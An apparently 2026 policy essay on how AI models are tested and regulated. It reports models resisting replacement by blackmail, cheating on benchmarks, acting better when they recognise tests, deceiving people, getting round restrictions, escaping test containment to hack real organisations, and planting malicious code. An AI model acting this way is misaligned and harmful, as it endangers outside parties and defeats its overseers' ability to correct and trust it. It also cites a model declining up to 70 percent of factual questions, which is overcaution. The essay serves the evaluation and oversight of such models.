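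In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide layoffs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because of a production fault. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reported that in a survey that May, only 47 percent of the Boeing employees who responded agreed that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards.

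Boeing has nevertheless regained much of its authority. The FAA took back from Boeing the authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. FAA (2026) reports that the two sets of inspections produced comparable findings over eight months. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has been able to issue the certificates for all new aircraft of both types.

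This was a sensible experiment, and much better than the FAA's attempt to return the authority in 2023. According to View from the Wing, that attempt relied on only three inspections for the 787. If Boeing's inspectors had been overlooking defects, they should have reported fewer than the FAA's inspectors did. But Boeing knew that its authority depended on the comparison, and its inspectors may become less careful now that the trial has ended. The FAA says it will continue its own inspections and audits.

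The change does not let Boeing approve new designs. The FAA cleared the largest MAX model, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026 after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

### System cards and release decisions

AI developers have the same practical advantages as Boeing. Their employees can test a model while it is still in training, examine its internal workings and use versions that do not refuse dangerous requests. They do not need acceptance from a regulator, as firewalled laboratories do from the CPSC, or legal authority, as Boeing's representatives do from the FAA. Since January 2026, however, a California law has protected employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks.

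Developers publish many of their results in a system card, a document usually released with a new model. It describes tests of what dangerous things the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how it behaves when it has a chance to deceive or harm someone. It often also explains which safeguards the developer's own safety policy requires for the model.

Some system cards contain results that a company might have preferred to hide. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic reported a test in which the model worked for a fictional company and read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

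Readers still have to trust the developer about what it left out. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes precise test conditions or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Developers have also been largely free to decide whether and when to publish. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model, and Google published its equivalent for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model became available.

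Outsiders can test a released model to see whether it behaves as the system card describes. They generally cannot repeat tests on versions without safeguards or on unreleased models.

The developer also decides whether the results are good enough for release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he appoints decides. A committee of the board can reverse the decision. This partly separates the testers from the decision, but everyone involved belongs to the same organisation.

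### GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that a planned update to its GPT-4o model behaved slightly oddly. OpenAI gave more weight to its other tests, which looked good, and to the users who had tried the update and liked it, so it released the update. The new version flattered people and agreed with them excessively, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later admitted that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

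In-house tests had more effect in September 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model with this fault might, for example, be allowed to repair one computer program and then change another without permission.

This is good evidence that in-house testing can stop a release even when that costs the company money, but weaker evidence that it usually will. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it might have decided differently under less scrutiny. Outsiders also cannot count the models that did badly in similar tests and were released anyway.

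Withholding a model from the public also does not determine how the company uses it internally. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm without being released. A manufacturer can lock away a toy that fails its test, but an AI developer may want to use an unreleased model for its own research.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a partial substitute for independent testing. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings in August. The companies relaxed some of the safeguards around the models that would have interfered with the tests.

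Both companies reported some results that were unfavourable to their own models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes.

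A competitor has the expertise to test a frontier model, does not depend on the developer's fees, and may even want to find faults. But when two companies test each other's models, both have a reason to be lenient. And because each has developed its tests largely on its own models, differences in the scores may partly reflect the tests rather than the models.

The exchange covered models already on the market, so it could not have delayed their release. Access also depended on a rival's goodwill. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said access for safety evaluations would continue. Both companies have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which could let people other than competitors examine models before release.

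## What makes an AI model harder to test than a product

A laboratory that tests toys for lead has a legal limit, an official method for measuring lead, and a toy that will contain the same amount next year. Outside evaluators of AI models, even those working inside OpenAI or Anthropic, will have no agreed limit or method. The developer can also change the model after the test, and the result depends on how hard the evaluator tries.

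### No agreed limit and no settled method

The lead limit rests on knowledge of what lead does to children. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a capability threshold, a level of some dangerous skill above which a developer should add safeguards or hold the model back. Developers have written their own thresholds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* before it took its present name in February 2025. The paper calls a comprehensive set of clearly defined thresholds the "gold standard" and reports that the institute had begun work on them. At that time, AISI thought the science was too new for an evaluation to certify that a model was safe.

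To set a threshold, someone has to work out how a skill could lead to harm. If the worry is that a model will help amateurs attack a power station, evaluators must decide which skills amateurs lack and then test whether the model supplies them. They cannot safely test a real attack, so they have to use a harmless substitute and show that it predicts how a real one would go. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of a low score in others. A toy laboratory doesn't need a substitute because it can measure the lead in a toy directly.

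Evaluators also choose among very different methods. Automated question sets take a few days. Experts can probe a model by hand for a week or two, but they usually try each scenario only once, so they don't learn whether the result would repeat. Studies that compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help can take several weeks. AISI planned to begin with the quick tests and run slower ones only if the results were worrying, so if a quick test wrongly found nothing, nobody would run the slower test that would have corrected it. AISI did not yet know how well the quick tests predicted the slow ones.

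### A product that changes after the test

A toy maker must have its toy retested after a material change, such as a new paint. AI developers frequently make material changes by retraining models, adjusting the surrounding software and adding tools such as web search, often under the same product name. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

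Outsiders can also make a model more capable without changing the model itself. AISI's reasons for testing again include new agent software and newly discovered ways around safeguards. A developer may not know that someone else has found a better way to use its model, whereas a toy maker knows when it has changed its paint supplier. Rules that require retesting when the manufacturer makes a material change would therefore miss some changes that call for a new test.

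AI models are easier to test than toys in one respect. Copies of the same weights are identical, whereas two necklaces in a batch of ten might contain lead. However, the evaluator has to know that the public will get the version it tested, and it has to run each test several times because a model can give different answers to the same question.

### Drawing a capability out

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Evaluators reword their instructions, train the model further on similar tasks, get round its refusals, or give it software tools, and each of these can raise its score. AISI admitted that it was a long way from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a determined attacker would. Evaluators can also overestimate a model's ability if they refine their instructions on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so AISI keeps the two sets of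 tasks separate.

Evaluators can underestimate an AI model's hacking skill if they don't try hard enough to draw it out, just as chemists measure too little lead if they don't dissolve the whole sample. Chemists can detect this mistake by testing a material whose lead content they already know, but AI evaluators have no reference model with a known level of hacking skill, so they can't tell how much they have missed. Several laboratories could test the same model and compare scores, as in proficiency testing, but if none of them tried hard enough, they would agree on a score that was too low.

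### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every developer's models, and with it a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, four of which appear below.

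| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With OpenAI's features and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. More reasoning did not always help. On the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with none as with a little. Higher spending does not explain the better score, since the best run with OpenAI's features cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000.

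Both scores are correct. The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike, but an evaluator who wants to know how capable a model could be when a customer uses it needs the other harness as well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made this point in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize now labels the two kinds of score, but reports can easily omit the labels. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, press reports, including TNW's own earlier coverage, widely compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent.

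Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that scored over 80 percent. One laboratory would clear Astra without them and another would not, although both had measured correctly. A guard band would help little, because it allows for measurement error and these laboratories would be measuring different things. The decision rule would have to specify the harness, the reasoning setting and the budget, and it should also specify who chooses them. A developer would like the harness that gives 99.9 percent when advertising its model, but might prefer the other one when it has to show that the model is below a safety threshold.

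### Eleven hours, 71 hours or 270 hours

METR measures how capable a model is by its 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of doing the task.

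METR scored the same runs in three ways.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. It is so wide because excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model.

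Suppose a rule set the limit at 40 hours, about one working week. Under METR's standard method, the model would be well below it, and even the top of the interval would only reach the limit. If METR left the cheating out, the estimate would be over the limit, but the true value could easily be under. If METR counted cheating as success, the model would be far over. The laboratory measured the lead in the toy car before applying a decision rule, but here the evaluator needs a rule about cheating before it has a measurement.

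There are reasonable arguments for each choice. A model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the task, so counting this as success overstates what it can do honestly. But finding a fault in the test also takes skill, which a safety evaluator may care about. METR had a rule in advance and published the other results alongside the standard one, as a careful laboratory should when its usual method stops giving useful answers. It did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

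Two laboratories that scored cheating the same way could still get different results, because METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research dramatically. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. The judgement may well be sound, but another laboratory could not reproduce it by repeating METR's measurement.

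### Faulty questions in two coding tests

A test can also give the wrong result because its questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model writes a fix, and a computer runs hidden checks to see whether the fix works. Three experts reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent. In one case, the hidden checks accepted a solution only if it gave a piece of code a particular name that the instructions did not mention. The audit covered problems that the model found hard, so the 59.4 percent rate may not hold for the whole set of 500. But even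 if all the other problems were fine, about 82 of the 500 would be faulty. If a model could not solve any of those honestly, its highest possible score would be about 84 percent, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9 percent.

OpenAI also found an error that raised scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI probed three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

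OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI-assisted reviewers judged 200 of the test's 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 percent of tasks unsolvable. The figures probably differ partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose checks were too easy to pass.

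Models had nevertheless scored as high as 80.3 percent. With 27 to 34 percent of tasks broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8 to 14 percent of the total. Some checks would have accepted incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied answers from the software project's history, and that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

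OpenAI has an interest in which tests people use to rank its models, and it used its own AI to help with the second audit, but it also published evidence against its own earlier advice. Its findings also show why agreement between laboratories can be misleading. Two laboratories that run SWE-Bench Pro in the same way should get similar scores, but both scores will include the same faulty tasks. A decision rule based on such a score should require someone other than the author to check the questions first, and again when models start to do well.

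### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test. The model can learn this because its training includes many tests and much writing about them. If it then behaves better during tests, evaluators will underestimate the risk.

Measurements of how well models recognise tests are still rough. In a 2025 paper, Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. In the same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated safety evaluation. METR noticed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026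 but gave no rate. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without behaving differently.

Each level of access lets an evaluator check different things.

| Access | What the evaluator can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | What the model does when asked, and whether its safeguards hold | Whether a refusal conceals knowledge, and whether the model recognised the test |
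| Grey-box | Whether the reasoning text mentions a test, if the developer provides it, and how likely other answers were | Recognition that leaves no trace in the reasoning text |
| White-box | Whether behaviour changes when the evaluator suppresses internal signals linked to tests, and whether retraining brings out a hidden capability | How the company uses the model, and what has gone wrong there |

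Anthropic tried the white-box method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests.

The last row of the table also has a gap that even access to the weights would not fill. METR learned of incidents inside OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to deceive people or get round restrictions. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour, and would worry more if a later model showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A lower lead reading is always better news about a toy, but a clean result from an AI model can mean either that the model is safe or that it hides its faults well. METR thinks evaluators cannot settle this with a traditional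 test before release, and need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Containment

Unlike a toy, an AI agent, a model that can use computer tools to carry out a task, may affect people outside the laboratory while it is being tested. The risk is greatest in cybersecurity evaluations, where the evaluator asks the model to break into a practice system and often switches off some of its safeguards to see how much it can do. An AI laboratory should therefore have to prove that it can contain the models it tests, just as a chemical laboratory proves that it can measure lead. In 2026, containment failed at a developer, in test environments that a private contractor provided, and at a government institute.

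The most serious failure was at OpenAI, whose models got past the controls that kept them off the internet during internal evaluations in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they also gained access to a customer of Modal Labs and to a user's account at another service.

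A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, 23 days after the first alert, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

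OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. All three involved test environments belonging to Irregular, the private evaluator. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding between the two companies, which left internet access on although the models had been told there was none. The incidents involved only six runs, about one in 23,500, but the earliest dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* puts the start of the review at 23 July, and Anthropic had found all three incidents by the next day.

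The models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion but then abandoned it, and a newer research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. OpenAI disclosed that an error at Irregular had also given its models internet access. A single mistake by a contractor can affect every developer that relies on it.

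AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case at a government institute, which ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding.

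AISI had deliberately given its models internet access, so they did not break out of anything. The institute had accepted the risk of that access with weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the model treat the task as impossible within the rules.

| Tester | What happened | Causes within the organisation | How it came to light |
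|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in-house | Models compromised OpenAI's own systems, Hugging Face's and others | Isolation failed, and staff did not stop the test after an early alert | The victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified the source |
| Anthropic, in test environments from Irregular | Models entered the systems of three organisations | The companies misunderstood who had closed off the internet, and nobody caught it | Anthropic searched its old records after OpenAI's disclosure |
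| AISI, a government institute | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, with no evidence of real harm | Open internet access by default, and no monitoring designed to watch the test live | General security monitoring raised an alert, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour |

The number of incidents is not enough to judge which kind of tester is safest, because the three organisations ran different tests and AISI's gave the models much more freedom. AISI's 122 runs were also not independent of each other, since some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. AISI seems to have responded fastest once alerted, but a few days had already passed by then, and its independence from developers did nothing to prevent the incident. All three organisations relied at some point on an assumption about internet access or the models' behaviour that nobody was checking while the test ran.

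The remedies are similar whoever owns the laboratory. Before a dangerous test, someone outside the test team should confirm that the environment is closed, or that its few openings lead only where they should. Someone with the authority to stop the test should watch it as it runs. When a contractor supplies the environment, the contract should specify who checks what. An accreditor could also run a drill by sending harmless but unauthorised traffic out of the test environment and timing how long the laboratory takes to notice. Like a proficiency test, this would give better evidence of how the laboratory performs than its written procedures do.

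AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and it planned to have METR review the incident. OpenAI said in August that it would bring together government institutes, private evaluators and other developers to improve how they run high-risk tests, Shepparton News reported. But a model that cannot reach the internet cannot download the tools a real attacker would use, so stricter containment may make it look less capable than it is.

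### ISO/IEC 17025 and the first standards for AI evaluation

Accreditors could already apply much of ISO/IEC 17025 to AI evaluators. Its rules on staff and impartiality apply directly. It also requires records detailed enough to repeat the work, which for ARC-AGI-3 would include the harness and the reasoning setting. A decision rule agreed beforehand would cover how to score cheating. The requirement to check that a method suits its purpose would have meant auditing the coding problems before relying on the scores.

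Two further requirements bear directly on the containment failures. A laboratory must tell outside suppliers what it needs and check that they provide it, and it must have a procedure for halting work that does not meet its own requirements. But the standard is designed to ensure valid results. It covers laboratory conditions that could spoil a measurement but barely addresses harm that the thing under test could cause to people outside the laboratory, so accreditors would need to add requirements for containment.

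Other requirements do not yet transfer well to AI models. Evaluators cannot trace a score to a recognised measurement standard, because there is no standard unit of hacking ability. They can estimate how much a score would vary across repeated runs, but they have no comparable way to estimate how much capability they failed to draw out.

Standards bodies have begun to fill some of these gaps. In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, covering how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. A second NIST report, published in February, covers the statistics. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. The wider accuracy is usually what people want to know, but it is less certain.

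ISO and the IEC have concentrated on organisations. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how a company manages its AI work, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, covers the bodies that certify companies against it. The certificate covers a company's procedures, not what any particular model can do. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC opened a draft on quality management for AI providers to public comment, and it also deals with procedures. None of these documents sets a limit for a dangerous capability, so an evaluator that followed all of them would still need a pass mark from another source, which at present is usually the developer's own safety policy.

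## Government institutes that test AI models

A government could set safety thresholds for AI models, as Congress did for lead in toys. So far, governments have mostly tested models and given advice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine many of the most capable models before release, but neither can block a release. The European Union's AI Office can have a dangerous model taken off the market, but it is still building the facilities to test one.

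### Legal basis, staff and money

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, it does not approve or ban models but passes its findings to developers so that they can strengthen their safeguards. AISI is a directorate of the government's science department. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer.

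CAISI belongs to NIST, the standards agency within the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it, and no statute defines its job. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), around the time an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most of its work appeared under the older name.

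CAISI is very small. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan, and reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply that AISI gets $80 million to $90 million a year. CAISI's regular budget is less than half of what Congress recommended for NIOSH's work on protective equipment.

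The AI Office is part of the European Commission and gets its powers from the EU's AI Act. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as people who could test a model.

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own | AI Act |
| How it gets models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary offers and, since August 2026, legal demands |
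| Who sees the results | The developer, other government bodies, and the public when AISI publishes | The developer and other agencies, but not the public since June 2026 | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| Power over a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model and fine its developer |

### More than 40 evaluations

The American institute signed its first agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. CAISI also reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

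That number shows that CAISI has been busy, but not how often it found a serious problem or changed a developer's plans, and it may include several evaluations of the same model. Transformer found that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had. This suggests that AISI's larger budget helps it find more vulnerabilities. But the developers chose what to list, and some of CAISI's findings may be classified.

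### AISI's results for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. AISI tested the model and reported that it solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. The model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

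A public tester can check a developer's alarming claims as well as its reassuring ones. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, suggested in October that industry warnings about human extinction might be partly marketing, according to cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. AISI's results supported Anthropic's claim about hacking, though AISI could not test a claim about extinction.

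AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the model's task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs. The public version has filters, so customers would probably see this less often. AISI published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, so early customers did not have it when deciding whether to use Astra.

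### Problems that developers fixed

OpenAI described some of its work with both institutes in September 2025. AISI had begun testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse that May, before the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, which OpenAI used to improve its filters. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites about 50 percent of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but the product was already on the market.

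These examples show that government testers can find faults that a well-funded developer missed. But they come from OpenAI, which would naturally choose cases that ended well. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the weaknesses reported by the institutes OpenAI decided not to fix.

This kind of testing is also partly consultancy. The tester finds a weakness, the developer fixes it, and the tester tries again. AISI has less of a conflict of interest than the Building Research Establishment, whose staff advised manufacturers on its own fire tests, because AISI issues no certificate and so never has to pass or fail a safeguard it helped design. If a law made a model's release conditional on AISI's findings, AISI might need different people to advise developers and to judge their safeguards.

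### Secret knowledge and models without safeguards

To judge how dangerous a model's detailed answer about making a chemical weapon is, an evaluator has to know whether the answer is right and whether it goes beyond what anyone can find in a library. The people best able to judge this often work for governments and cannot share what they know with a private company. CAISI can bring them in through a task force of specialists from several agencies, and its agreements allow tests in classified facilities.

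Secret questions are also less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. In October 2026 the company Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI and kept private. The questions cover knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best of roughly 30 models answered about 67 percent correctly. Models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

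The partnership is less independent of AI developers than it looks. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale AI in 2025, far above the 10 percent stake at which a toy-testing laboratory counts as the manufacturer's own. There is no sign that Meta influenced DualChem, but a government that wants a test independent of developers should probably not share the work with a company that one of them nearly half owns.

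Secrecy also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. OpenAI's reviewers found SWE-Bench Pro's faulty tasks because they could read them. If a classified test has faulty tasks, only people with a security clearance can find them.

Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Testing these versions lets the institute tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. It also shows what a criminal might be able to do with the model after bypassing its safeguards or stealing it. The institute then has to test the safeguards separately, because ordinary users will use the version that has them.

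Private evaluators can also have this second advantage, as some developers have given them similar versions. A developer may still find it easier to trust an institute with secure facilities and staff who face criminal penalties for leaks, but AISI's unsanctioned internet actions in July showed that a state laboratory can also lose control of a model. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident and tightened its controls with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It resumed most testing only in the week of 1 October. As with NIOSH's faulty fume hoods, a problem at one national laboratory held up part of the country's testing.

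### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It places duties on federal agencies but none on developers. The order gave the agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and choose the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

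The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can improve the security of systems such as power grids.

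The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. If a developer gives its partners a model a month before the public, the government could see it up to two months before the public does. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that allowed three days would also be within the terms. A draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

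The order states that its section on model testing does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models. It does not name CAISI. The agencies consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, who has no other role in the order. Transformer reported, however, that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards.

The administration finished the arrangement in early August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but there is much less reason to hide the rules on who tests, for how long and what happens afterwards. Unless those rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that claims to have cooperated gave the government a useful chance to test its model.

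The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch its errors. NIOSH also combines several roles when it tests masks, but manufacturers can read its procedures and run the same tests. The Federation recommends bringing in research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have the necessary security facilities and do not depend on developers for money. This would take extra time, but it would let an outside body check the secret test without making it public.

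### Stopping a model without a licence

The US government has blocked AI models even without a licensing system. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline, and that the results had little influence. It instead describes a struggle between senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders.

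A developer cannot prepare for a government decision to block its model, because nobody has told it which test result would lead to one. A formal rule might give the government less freedom than export controls do, but it would give the test results more weight.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill on 10 November that would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before releasing them or after substantially modifying them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to test a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This would protect developers from the kind of standstill mask makers faced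 in 2025, but a staff shortage at the NSA could let a dangerous model through. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the job instead.

OpenAI has also called for mandatory testing by CAISI before models are released, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The article says such reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could keep cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. OpenAI would benefit commercially from the proposal, though that does not make it wrong.

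### Britain's access to American models

Almost all the models AISI most needs to test come from American companies, which can refuse to let it test them. In a September 2026 letter, AISI wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

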